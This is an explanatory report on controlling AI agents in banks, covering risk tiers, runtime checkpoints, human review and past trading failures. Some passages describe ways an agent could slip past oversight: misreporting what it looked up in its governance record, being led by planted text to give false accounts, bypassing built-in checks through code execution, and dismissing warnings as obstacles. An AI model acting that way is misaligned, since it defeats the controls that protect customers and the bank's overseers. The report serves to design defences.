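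IMDA's framework does look at each use, but it gives no points or thresholds, so firms have to turn its factors into tiers themselves. It is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes. One of the framework's case studies shows how the software company Dayos set tiers for an agent that handles internal IT requests. Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests fell into the lowest tier, where the agent acts alone and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

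Dayos assigned tiers to kinds of action rather than to the agent as a whole. This suits agents with mixed duties, and a bank could similarly put small and large refunds in different tiers. The scores warrant some scepticism. Dayos rates password resets as low in severity and fully reversible, but an impostor who obtains one could copy data before the password is changed again, and that can't be undone. The case study is also Dayos's own account and gives no error figures for each tier.

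*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), published by the Responsible AI Institute, offers a more formal scheme. The user scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, authority to act, reversibility, memory and control over other agents. A single 3 puts the agent in the high tier, and so does level 5 on the autonomy scale of Feng and colleagues. This "critical dimension" rule is meant to stop eleven low scores from hiding one high score.

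Liu and colleagues also calculate an average, which they say separates the medium tier from the low one, but it can't affect the result. The low tier requires a 1 on every dimension, and an agent whose average reaches the medium threshold of 1.5 must have at least one score of 2 or more, which already rules out the low tier. The highest score alone therefore determines the tier, which makes the scheme cautious but blunt. Of the seven typical agents they score as illustrations, four are high, three medium and none low.

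Liu and colleagues describe their transaction agent as a system that executes payments, purchases and claims, yet they give it 1 for authority to act, which their rubric reserves for read-only or advisory systems. Full authority to execute transactions would score 3 and move the agent from the medium tier to the high tier. Meanwhile, a decision-support tool that only gives advice is in the high tier because it reads regulated data. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and the transaction agent's score suggests that detailed written definitions only partly solve the problem.

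### Three agents scored

The scores and thresholds in this example are illustrative and do not come from any regulator or bank. Each agent gets 1 to 3 points on each of seven factors, based on how its owner proposes to run it, before the bank adds any controls.

| Factor | Meeting summariser | Refund agent | Credit-limit agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from one error | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| People affected | 1 | 3 | 3 |
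| Power of its tools | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Difficulty of undoing an action | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Complexity | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reliance on a supplier | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **9** | **15** | **18** |
| **Average** | **1.29** | **2.14** | **2.57** |

The summariser scores 3 for supplier reliance because the bank buys it as a finished product. The refund agent scores 2 for tools because it can pay only the card that made the original payment. The credit-limit agent scores 3 for harm because a wrong increase can lead someone into debt they can't repay, and a wrong cut can leave them unable to pay for something essential. The bank can restore the old limit, but it can't undo all the harm already done.

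If the bank treats an average below 1.5 as low, 1.5 to below 2.5 as medium, and anything higher as high, the three agents fall into three different tiers. If it instead rated any agent with a 3 as high, all three would be in the high tier, including the meeting summariser, and reviewers would have to spend time checking meeting notes. The bank could compromise by treating only some factors as critical. A 3 for harm or for difficulty of undoing an action would then put an agent in the high tier whatever its average, but a 3 for supplier reliance alone would not.

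The bank can then attach controls:

| Control tier | Meeting summariser (low) | Refund agent (medium) | Credit-limit agent (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated controls | Opens only meetings that its user attended | $200 ceiling without approval, $50,000 daily cap, kill switch | Can propose a new limit but has no tool to apply it; kill switch |
| Human review | User corrects the draft | Officer approves larger refunds and samples small ones | Credit officer decides every case |
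| Independent oversight | Occasional check that the tier is still right | Test before launch and after a change of model | Full test before every change, including for unfair treatment of groups |
| Management reporting | Inventory entry | Weekly figures to the head of cards | Senior approval before launch, regular report to the board |

The controls restrict the credit-limit agent the most, since its owner wanted it to change limits alone and the bank now allows it only to advise. The owner might ask for a new score because the agent's autonomy has fallen from 3 to 1 and its tools are weaker. The bank should refuse to lower the tier on those grounds. Otherwise, requiring a human decision would lower the agent's tier, the lower tier would no longer require that decision, and the agent could change limits alone. A bank can avoid this loop by recording one score before controls and another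 after. The first sets the tier, and the second shows managers the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the controls working.

### When a low tier stops being accurate

A risk score describes an agent as it was when it was assessed. Suppose a bank pilots an agent that waives late fees of up to $10 and handles 50 requests a day. If it wrongly waives the fee in 4% of requests, the bank loses at most $20 a day, so a low tier seems reasonable. The bank then opens the agent to all its card customers, without giving it new tools or raising the $10 limit, and requests rise to 20,000 a day. At the same error rate, the agent makes 800 wrong waivers a day, costing the bank up to $8,000 daily, or up to about $2.9 million a year.

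A bank should therefore score an agent's expected daily total as well as each single action, and record the expected volume in its inventory. Software can then alert the risk team when the actual volume passes, say, twice that figure. Liu and colleagues recommend a new assessment when an agent's capabilities, tools or deployment context change. IMDA suggests a review after changes such as model updates, modified tools, a shift in business context or worse performance. Neither list includes a rise in volume, so a bank that uses either should add it.

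IMDA would also allow lighter review for minor changes, such as "prompt refinements". That needs care with agents, because the prompt contains their instructions. If someone changes "ask an officer when unsure" to "resolve the case where possible", the agent becomes more autonomous without any change to its model or tools.

Passing work to other agents can also raise the risk. The meeting summariser is harmless while people read its notes. But suppose a café owner tells a branch manager that she expects her costs to double, and the summariser writes that she expects her income to double. If the credit-limit agent uses the note, a low-tier tool has influenced a high-tier decision. The agent may propose a much higher limit, and the credit officer may see only the summary and a tidy argument based on it. IMDA describes such cascades. It also describes conflicts between agents, such as when a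 support agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks them. Testing either agent alone wouldn't reveal the conflict.

Liu and colleagues give a group of connected agents the highest tier of any member. This is safe, but as a bank connects more of its systems, almost everything could end up in the top tier and the tiers would lose their purpose. The alternative is to control the connection. The credit-limit agent could take income figures only from verified payslips or accounts and ignore meeting notes, so the summariser could stay in the low tier. IMDA recommends mapping how untrusted data moves through a system, which would help a bank find such connections before an error spreads through them.

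IMDA reports that the pharmaceutical company MSD, by default, keeps agents inside suppliers' products from acting outside those products. It does this because each supplier has tested its agent only in its own environment. A bank could do the same with the agent in its meeting software. It would lose some convenience but have far fewer combinations to assess.

### Owners gain by scoring low

An agent's owner usually knows the most about it, so it makes sense for the owner to fill in the form. But the owner also has the strongest reason to keep the score down. At MSD, agents with little autonomy go through a lightweight process, while more autonomous ones need an architecture review and, at the highest levels, software that enforces policy as the agent runs. Any firm with sensible tiers will have a similar gap in time and cost between low and high scores. Because many scores are debatable,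 an owner can argue for a lower one without lying.

In the example above, the owner of the credit-limit agent could argue that its autonomy deserves a 2, since staff can read its logs. If the bank relied on averages, that one-point change would lower the average from 2.57 to 2.43 and move the agent from high to medium. The critical rule on harm prevents this. But if the owner also persuaded the bank that most wrong limits do only moderate harm, the agent would move to the medium tier. Critical factors make a low score harder to get, but they also show the owner which score to dispute.

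The owner can propose the tier, but the second line should confirm it, at least for any agent that can move money or affect a customer's rights. It also helps to replace questions of judgement, such as how autonomous the agent is, with questions of fact, such as whether it can send a payment that no person has approved. The risk team can check a factual answer against the permissions in the central identity system, which leaves less room for negotiation. A bank can also treat any unscored agent as high-risk, so that owners gain nothing by delaying the assessment.

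Checking every form closely would recreate the burden that tiering should relieve. The second line can quickly review all the high scores and check a random sample of the low ones, where an owner's underestimate of risk does the most harm. It can also compare losses and complaints across tiers. If low-tier agents cause as much trouble as medium-tier ones, the bank's thresholds or scores are wrong.

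Owners can also get a lower score honestly, by asking for a less powerful agent. OCBC's private bank, Bank of Singapore, uses a system of agents to draft memos on where customers' wealth came from. OCBC told IMDA that these agents extract, draft and check within narrow tasks, that they start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and that people make the decisions. An owner who gives up a payment tool to get approval faster makes the bank safer, as long as nobody adds the tool back later without rescoring the agent.

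## How do automated controls stop an agent's action before it takes effect?

Once a bank assigns an agent to a risk tier, software must apply that tier's limits every time the agent tries to act. A runtime control does this by checking each tool request before it reaches the program that would carry it out. For the refund agent, this check runs about 2,000 times a day.

The main public specification for such controls in finance is *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published on 3 July 2026. According to *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), a software vendor's commentary, MAS's BuildFin.ai programme wrote the white paper with eight industry members, including HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa.

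SAFR is an industry proposal. It is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and it doesn't signal that either will follow (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions*, 2026). In *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards*, Charltons Quantum still expects inspectors to ask about it, because earlier MAS frameworks began as voluntary work with industry and later shaped supervision. Although this is only a forecast, a Singapore bank whose controls differ greatly from SAFR's should probably be ready to explain why.

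### One refund, check by check

In the $84 refund example, the agent has to fill in a "governance envelope" before the payment can go out. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes this as a single structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The envelope would hold the amount, the card, the transaction number, the reason and a list of what the agent looked up. The software then runs its checks. Under SAFR, the identity check comes first, and the order of the others below is one sensible arrangement.

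The software checks that the agent's credentials match an entry in the bank's registry. It would block the action if it came from an unregistered copy of the refund agent, or from the real agent after the bank had suspended it.

The next control checks the action against the agent's mandate, the authority a named person has given it. For example, the head of cards might have authorised the agent to settle disputes over retail card payments until the end of March. The control would then block a mortgage fee refund or any refund in April. A narrower permission check determines whether the agent may use a particular tool on a particular account. The refund tool accepts only the card that made the payment, so it rejects a request naming another card even when the dispute is within the mandate.

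The software then checks the value limits. The refund is under the $200 ceiling, and the software adds it to the day's total to check that the total stays under $50,000. This second check is harder because the agent may handle many disputes at once. If it has already paid out $49,900 and two $84 refunds arrive together, each would pass if checked alone, but both would take the total to $50,068. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026) describes SAGE-Fin, a control system for market agents that includes a reservation step before final authorisation. A similar step would help here by setting aside $84 of the daily cap for the first refund before the software checks the second.

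Policy rules cover most restrictions that can't be written as a limit. For example, the bank might allow only one refund per transaction, and none while its fraud team is investigating the account. SAFR puts such rules in a "controls repository", along with limits and mandates. Their sources include the firm's policies, regulation, product rules and instructions from users.

The earlier checks each have a yes-or-no answer, but the last one is a judgement of risk. Boksic lists the five factors SAFR uses to make it: reversibility, financial materiality, severity for the customer, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty or anomaly. An $84 refund is small, but the bank may struggle to get it back. If this is also the customer's fourth dispute of the month, the risk score might rise enough to send the case to an officer. SAFR also includes checks designed for AI, such as whether the evidence in the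 envelope is good enough, and these often give a probability too. A bank should let such scores make the result stricter but never looser. Otherwise, convincing evidence in the envelope could get a $5,000 refund approved despite a $200 limit.

The software then chooses one of SAFR's four outcomes. The refunds in this table are illustrations:

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The payment goes out | $84, with nothing unusual |
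| Observe | The payment goes out, with a flag for monitoring | $84, to a customer who has just changed her address |
| Escalate | The payment waits for a person | $260, or a fourth dispute in a month |
| Deny | The payment stops | A second refund for the same transaction |

"Observe" flags an action but doesn't stop it. The money has gone by the time anyone looks at the flag, so "observe" suits actions that the bank can reverse or whose losses it can afford.

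Escalation works only if someone responds. According to SAFR, escalation today is often just "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. Better escalation would send the officer the envelope, hold the refund, and pass the case to someone else if the officer doesn't respond within a set time. It would also have to send few enough cases that officers don't tire and start approving them unread.

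Finally, the software adds an entry to the audit log with the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome, the reason for it and the time each stage took. Nobody can delete an entry, and any later change leaves a trace. The log should include refusals as well as payments. If the agent tries to pay the wrong card 40 times in an hour, somebody should find out why, even if every attempt failed.

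### Gaps around the checkpoint

The agent supplies much of the information the checkpoint relies on. It could report that it had looked for complaints about the merchant when it had not. An attacker could also plant text that leads the agent to write a false but consistent account. SAFR acknowledges this problem, according to Boksic. A bank can reduce the danger by comparing the envelope with records that the agent can't edit, such as the payment system's log of every lookup. Boksic's employer sells software that captures this traffic, but any independent record would allow the same comparison.

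Some actions may also avoid the checkpoint altogether if the agent has another route to the payment system, such as an old password that still works. This can happen with either of the two ways to install SAFR that Fintech News Singapore describes. With native integration, the agent produces a governance record before each proposed action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts an existing agent's calls. A gateway suits a bank with agents it didn't build, but it probably has less information about the reason for a request.

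The checking software can break down. In *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling autonomous agents, the system then refuses or defers the action. Engineers call this failing closed, and safety shutdown systems in industrial plants often follow a similar principle. It is clearly right for a refund, since the customer can wait a day, but less clearly so for a payment that an agent must send by three o'clock to prevent a default. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, accept failing closed but want firms to document a manual route, with its own approvals and records, before any outage. Otherwise staff under pressure will find their own way round the control.

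### Why an instruction in a prompt is weaker

A bank could write "never refund more than $200" in the agent's prompt instead of using most of these controls, and the agent would usually comply. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that such an instruction makes a violation less likely but does not enforce the limit, because no mechanism stops the action if the model proposes it anyway.

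If the refund agent handles 2,000 disputes a day and its model follows the instruction in 99.9% of them, it would break the rule about twice a day, or 730 times a year. An attacker can cause many more failures by finding wording that makes the model break the rule and reusing it. If the refund tool itself rejects anything above $200, the wording makes no difference. Charltons Quantum describes forbidden actions under SAFR as "structurally unavailable rather than merely prohibited".

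*Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) reports that an April note from the International Monetary Fund contrasted agents' variable answers with the consistency that payment systems need. A fixed check between the agent and the payment system can make decisions predictable even when the agent's proposals vary.

Kaptein and colleagues distinguish checks enforced from outside the agent from checks that a developer builds into the agent's own software. An agent that can write and run code could, in principle, bypass its built-in checks. The bank also can't audit or update those checks separately from the agent.

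Gong and colleagues tested this difference with a prototype at University College London. In the first arrangement, the agent could reach the payment system directly. In the second, the software that coordinated the agent ran common checks before each payment. In the third, their own design, a separate program checked the request and issued a signed token that could be used once, and only for that recipient, amount and payment route. The payment system then verified the token, so nobody could use approval for one payment to make a different one.

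Gong and colleagues ran 36 simulated attacks, nine kinds in each of four areas of finance, including swapped recipients, expired mandates and repeated requests. The direct arrangement let through all 36, the coordinating software let through 20, and the separate program let through none. All three accepted the eight legitimate requests. Gong and colleagues call the coordinating software "prompt policy", although it used coded checks rather than instructions to a model. No language model took part, so the test doesn't estimate how often a real agent would misbehave. It does show that a check can pass a request and still fail to protect the payment if someone can alter or repeat the request afterwards.

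Prompts are still worth writing well, because an agent that rarely asks for a forbidden refund wastes less of the officers' time. A prompt can also express things no permission can, such as being patient with a confused customer. Permissions enforce whatever the bank has entered, so if someone types a ceiling of $2,000 instead of $200, the software will apply the wrong number.

### When the agent belongs to a customer

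A bank can register its own agents and choose their tools, but it can't do this for agents that customers bring. Chia Der Jiun, MAS's managing director, told the Singapore FinTech Festival on 19 November 2026 that some people already give agents the login details for their financial accounts. He advised against this because there is "insufficient assurance of safety" (Tan, 2026, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*).

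Sharing a login with an agent defeats the first three checks. If the agent that moves a customer's savings to the best-paying account each week signs in with her password, the bank can't tell that software is acting. It also can't tell that she wanted the agent to touch only her savings, or that she cancelled the arrangement last month. The agent can therefore do anything she can, including emptying her current account.

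MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol to separate the two. Before deciding what to allow, a bank would identify the agent and establish whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, where it came from and how reliable it is (Goh (2026), in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). The bank could then set terms for that agent and give it a dedicated secure channel. In the savings example, the bank might let the agent move up to $5,000 a week between accounts in the customer's name and refuse everything else, even if the agent had her password.

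The name comes from "know your customer", the checks banks make on people before doing business with them. An agent's identity is probably easier to establish than its reliability. A company can sign a credential that proves it made the agent, but the credential doesn't prove that the agent understands instructions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a document that states what a deployed agent may do and how good the evidence for those limits is. The paper argues that without this document, runtime controls enforce limits that "no outside party can inspect". A bank dealing with a customer's agent is one such outside party.

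The protocol also leaves open who pays for an agent's mistakes, a question Chia raised in the speech. A good record would help settle a dispute by showing whether the customer's mandate, the agent or the bank's check was at fault, but someone still has to write the rule on compensation.

Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced on 6 September that they were working through BuildFin.ai on a way for card networks, wallets and marketplaces to recognise trusted agents across one another's systems, as Gordon reports. MAS and the Future of Finance Institute will also set up a sandbox, a controlled setting for trials. In one trial, companies would give agents mandates to move their cash, and the participating banks would set the terms for accepting each instruction. Hong Kong's banking regulator has launched Project SAGE to explore safeguards for autonomous transactions, according to *Know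 your agent* (Cheng, 2026).

### What automated trading has already taught

Years before language models could act as agents, some American brokers were letting clients' programs send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without checking them first. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, ended the practice with Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010. A broker with access to a market must have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital thresholds, orders with implausible prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates. With limited exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control. Its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

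The EU's technical standards for algorithmic trading, in force since January 2018, are more detailed. They require firms to limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. After a set number of repeated executions, a throttle must disable the trading system until a designated person turns it back on. Real-time alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event. A firm can send an order that its controls have blocked only in exceptional cases, after its risk staff have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. Firms must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every venue.

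Most of these controls would suit a payment agent. A throttle could pause the refund agent if it gave the same reason for 50 refunds in an hour. A kill switch would also help, but it can only cancel actions that haven't happened yet.

Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost over $460 million in roughly 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, about a year after it became subject to Rule 15c3-5. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, a technician had copied new trading code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders switched it on. The function should have stopped once it had filled an order, but years earlier Knight had moved the code that counted the filled shares without retesting the function. Knight's system made more than 4 million trades while handling 212 customer orders.

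Knight had the parts of a layered defence but hadn't connected them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million position limit, but passing it didn't automatically stop trading. The position monitor sent no alerts, so it depended on people watching it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. An automatic stop at the $2 million limit would not have depended on engineers finding the fault.

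Unlike Knight's position limit, the refund agent's daily cap limits losses even when nobody is watching. If the agent started approving every dispute at 9 a.m. and nobody noticed until evening, the bank would lose at most $50,000.

At Citigroup, the layers were connected but too loose. On 2 May 2022 a trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, which created an order for $444 billion. The notices that the FCA and the PRA published in May 2024 make it possible to follow the order through each layer:

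| Layer | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks | Rejected part of the basket | Stopped $255 billion |
| Soft warning | Listed 711 alerts in a pop-up that showed only the first 18 lines; the trader dismissed it | Stopped nothing, and $189 billion went on to a trading algorithm |
| Trading algorithm | Divided the order into pieces to sell through the day | Slowed the sale |
| Real-time monitoring | Staff took too long to escalate the alerts | Stopped nothing |
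| Cancellation | The trader cancelled the order | Ended the sale after about $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks stopped 57% of the order, but the remainder was still more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell. Citigroup had no block that would have rejected the whole basket. A crude cap of $1 billion per basket would have prevented the episode, which cost the firm about $48 million in trading losses and £61.6 million in fines.

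After the hard blocks, the layer that helped most was the algorithm's slow pace of selling. It was meant to get good prices, not to act as a safeguard, but it gave the trader time to cancel. An instant payment has no such delay. A bank could add one by holding any unusual batch of refunds for an hour, though honest customers would also have to wait.

Soft warnings suit agents even less than they suit traders. A person may hesitate before clicking through a pop-up, but an agent may treat it as an obstacle to its goal. If a bank keeps soft warnings, the software should send them to a staff member and never let the agent dismiss them.

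### The Binance theft

The trading cases began with mistakes, but an attacker can cause similar losses by taking over a system that already has the right permissions. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's "FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft..." (November 2026). According to Futurism's November report on Binance's own investigation, the hackers prepared for months, and their preparation included sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

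The tool was one of Binance's own. In "Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says" (The Jerusalem Post, November 2026), security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element in the attack and that the other steps needed no AI. That makes the theft mainly a case about privileges, meaning what a system may do once it has signed in. Someone who hijacks an internal tool gains its identity and permissions, and the tool will still pass a registry check because it is the one the firm registered.

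If attackers hijacked the refund agent, they could send payments only to cards that had made real purchases, up to $200 each and $50,000 a day in total. They couldn't raise either limit unless the agent also had permission to edit the controls repository. A firm can therefore ask what a thief could do with each agent, and remove any permissions the agent's job doesn't require. Permission to change limits, create new identities or approve withdrawals should belong to a different system from the one that proposes payments.

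### Harm spread over several permitted actions

A checkpoint that checks one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over many. Suppose a fraudster learns about the $200 ceiling and disputes ten charges of $190 over ten days. Each refund passes, and together they cost the bank $1,900. A limit on refunds per customer would catch this. But if the fraudster uses 50 accounts and makes one claim from each, the bank loses $9,500 without any customer looking unusual. To catch that, the software would have to detect that the accounts share a device or an address.

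Permitted actions of different kinds can also cause harm in combination. The refund agent is allowed to read a customer's account history and to email a merchant about a charge. If it puts part of the history in the email, it leaks private data. Kaptein and colleagues argue that ordinary access control can't prevent this because it normally ignores what the agent did earlier. A filter that looks for card numbers might also miss the leak, since the email could reveal the customer's debts in plain words.

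They propose policies that assess the whole path. Each policy is a function with four inputs: the agent's identity, its steps so far, its proposed next step, and the state of the organisation. The output is the probability that the next step would violate a rule. An email to the merchant might get a probability of 1% if the agent has seen only the disputed transaction, and 60% if it has just opened the full account history. The bank can then allow the first email and send the second to an officer. (These percentages are illustrative.)

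The organisation's state matters because several agents can break a rule together. In one example from Kaptein and colleagues, a bank separates an advisory agent from a trading agent so that confidential deals don't influence trades. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then delegates a task to the trading agent. Each acts within its permissions, but the exchange may pass confidential information to the trading agent. Software that monitors only one of the agents would miss this. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments. Somebody at the bank also still has to identify each dangerous sequence and estimate its risk.

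*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) is an open specification for software that intercepts each action and evaluates it alongside what has already happened in the session. Some actions are always forbidden, and whether others are allowed depends on the context. If a session covered only one conversation, though, the ten-day fraud would still get through. SAGE-Fin adds a step after execution that reconciles what happened and adjusts the agent's future authority. For example, a refund agent whose payments led to many complaints on Monday could start Tuesday with a lower payment limit.

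Checking paths may still not be enough, because some harm can appear only across many separate decisions. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) gives a credit example from Santander's AI laboratory. Each agent estimates an applicant's creditworthiness and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Two applicants might both have a true score of 700, with a penalty of 20 for the one with a long credit history and 60 for the one with a short history. If the pass mark is 660, the first gets a loan at 680 and the second is refused at 640. Every local check passes because the agents treat equal adjusted scores equally. Across thousands of applicants, however, people with short histories get fewer loans than equally reliable people with long ones.

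Their remedy is to compare the agents' behaviour as a group with what the bank expects. One candidate measure is

M₂ = 1 − D / log 2

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. M₂ is 1 if observed behaviour matches expectations exactly, and 0 if the two have nothing in common. Suppose the bank expects 10% of refunds to go to customers who have already had one that month, and the real share rises to 40%. M₂ falls only to about 0.91. A bank that set its alarm at 0.9 because it sounded strict would miss a fourfold increase, so it has to calibrate the threshold on its own data.

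De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues tested the idea in simulation. In one scenario they built for the test, this type of monitor gave an earlier warning than one that waited for prohibited outcomes. They do not claim it works in a real bank. Even an early alarm would come after some of the refunds had gone out, and a person would have to work out whether a fraud ring or a busy shopping season had caused it.

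## When does human review catch an agent's mistakes?

Several of the automated controls hand some cases to a person. A refund above $200 waits for a disputes officer, and someone has to find the cause of an alarm about an unusual pattern. In experiments, bank staff, fraud analysts and radiologists have often accepted bad advice from software. But a large Swedish trial of breast screening found that fewer human checks, aimed at the riskiest cases, can do at least as well as checking every case twice.

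### Forms of review

People can review an agent's work in four main ways:

| Form of review | When the person acts | Example with the refund agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Before each action | Officers approve all the refunds | Needs many reviewers, who tire |
| Approval above a threshold | Before the riskier actions | An officer approves refunds over $200 | Misses errors below the threshold |
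| Sampling | After the action | An officer checks 20 small refunds a day | Finds errors too late to prevent them |
| Supervision | While the agent works | A supervisor watches the figures and can pause the agent | Depends on someone noticing in time |

The Financial Stability Board used different names in its June draft. "Human-in-the-loop" means that a person approves every decision, which the Board thinks may suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as health insurance claims. "Human-on-the-loop" means that people step in periodically or when needed, for example when a customer using a chatbot sounds frustrated. With "human-in-command", people decide how much autonomy the agent has and set its limits, but don't review individual decisions. With "AI-in-the-loop", software does much of the monitoring and alerts a person.

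The Board also counts the kill switch and "contestability", a customer's right to appeal, as forms of oversight. Appeals are useful because the customer knows whether she made the purchase, and no officer does. But they catch only errors that hurt the customer, because a fraudster who receives a refund by mistake won't complain.

An approval threshold can be based on something other than a sum of money, as SAFR's risk factors show. A bank could also require approval when the agent reports low confidence in its answer, but this is a weak trigger because an agent that has misread a dispute may still report high confidence.

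### What the Board asks of reviewers

According to DIGIT, the Board asks firms in its final report of October to match human supervision to the risks, complexity and autonomy of each use. In its draft, the Board gave more detail on what makes oversight meaningful. It said reviewers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggested that firms reward the quality of reviewers' decisions, record when reviewers override the AI, and assign monitoring after launch to staff who didn't build the system. It also said firms should look into reviewers who approve everything and into frequent overrides, which may mean that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. The Board listed the belief that human involvement alone makes oversight effective as one of the misconceptions that weaken it.

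The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reads the draft as favouring human-in-command for agents, because the Board accepts that people can't watch every step. That is in some tension with the Board's October call for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses, but a bank can do both by reserving human review for the actions that could do the most harm.

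Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Board thought retaining overall accountability was more important than having a person approve an agent's actions. An executive can be accountable for the refund agent without reviewing any refunds. Accountability gives the executive a reason to build good controls, but it doesn't stop a wrong payment, so the bank still has to decide which cases a person should review.

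### How many people it takes

Suppose a bank's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. Reviewing them all would take about 333 hours a day, which would require 42 reviewers working eight hours without a break, or 56 with six productive hours each. With only ten reviewers, the bank could still report that a person had approved every action, but they would have about 29 seconds for each, even working eight hours without a break.

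A threshold keeps the review workload manageable. If 3% of 10,000 daily actions need approval, reviewers see 300 cases a day, which takes ten hours, or two people. But most errors still bypass review. Suppose 1% of all actions are wrong, which is 100 a day, and escalated actions are three times as likely as average to be wrong. Reviewers would then see nine of the errors, and the other 91 would go through. Thresholds mainly protect a bank from large single losses, so it also needs daily caps and sampling for the small errors.

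Firms can also save reviewers' time by having them review something larger than a single action. The Asian Banker reports that the bank whose analysts approve each of its agent's fraud rules monitors more than 80 million signals a day. That is far too many for people to check. A mistake in a rule affects many customers, so an hour spent reviewing one rule is probably more useful than an hour spent reviewing 30 of its alerts.

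The Financial Stability Board also described an insurer where AI drafts preliminary underwriting assessments from about 4,000 emailed requests a month. A draft takes about 45 seconds, whereas underwriters used to take one to three days to reply. Underwriters still review every draft. If each review took ten minutes, five people could handle the 200 drafts produced each working day, so full review is feasible here. But repeating the whole analysis would lose most of the time the AI saved, which creates pressure to skim, and an underwriter who only skims a draft might miss a wrong figure. The Board gave no error rates for the drafts before or after review.

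### Why attentive people miss errors

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Engineers automate a job because a machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check the machine's work. If the machine decides faster than a person can, or uses more information, the person can't verify its decisions as they happen. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

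She also argued that operators lose skills they no longer practise, although they need those skills most when the automation fails. DIGIT notes that the Board's final report includes deskilling among the risks. Some direct evidence of it now comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. At a bank, officers who see only the refunds over $200 may never learn what an ordinary dispute looks like.

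Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished two opposite failures in *Humans and Automation* (1997). People "misuse" automation when they rely on it too much, which includes automation bias, and "disuse" it when they ignore it, often because it has given too many false alarms. The Citigroup trader who dismissed a pop-up with 711 alerts is a fair example of disuse. A disputes officer could do both by accepting the agent's refunds without reading them and dismissing its fraud warnings.

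Rare errors are especially easy to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the same held for refunds, reviewers would miss a larger share of the agent's errors as those errors became rarer. Fewer errors would still get past them in total: 3 in 1,000 cases at a 1% error rate, compared with 35 at a 50% rate. But the bank shouldn't assume that officers who caught nearly every error during a troubled pilot will do so once the agent is mostly right.

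### How people do when they check AI

The most relevant experiment for lenders comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to make lending or hiring decisions with advice from either a fair AI or one that discriminated. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although participants' own prejudices still affected them.

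In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they clearly needed guidance on when to override the AI. Part of the difficulty is probably that a loan officer sees one applicant at a time, while discrimination, like the penalty for short credit histories, may show up only across many decisions.

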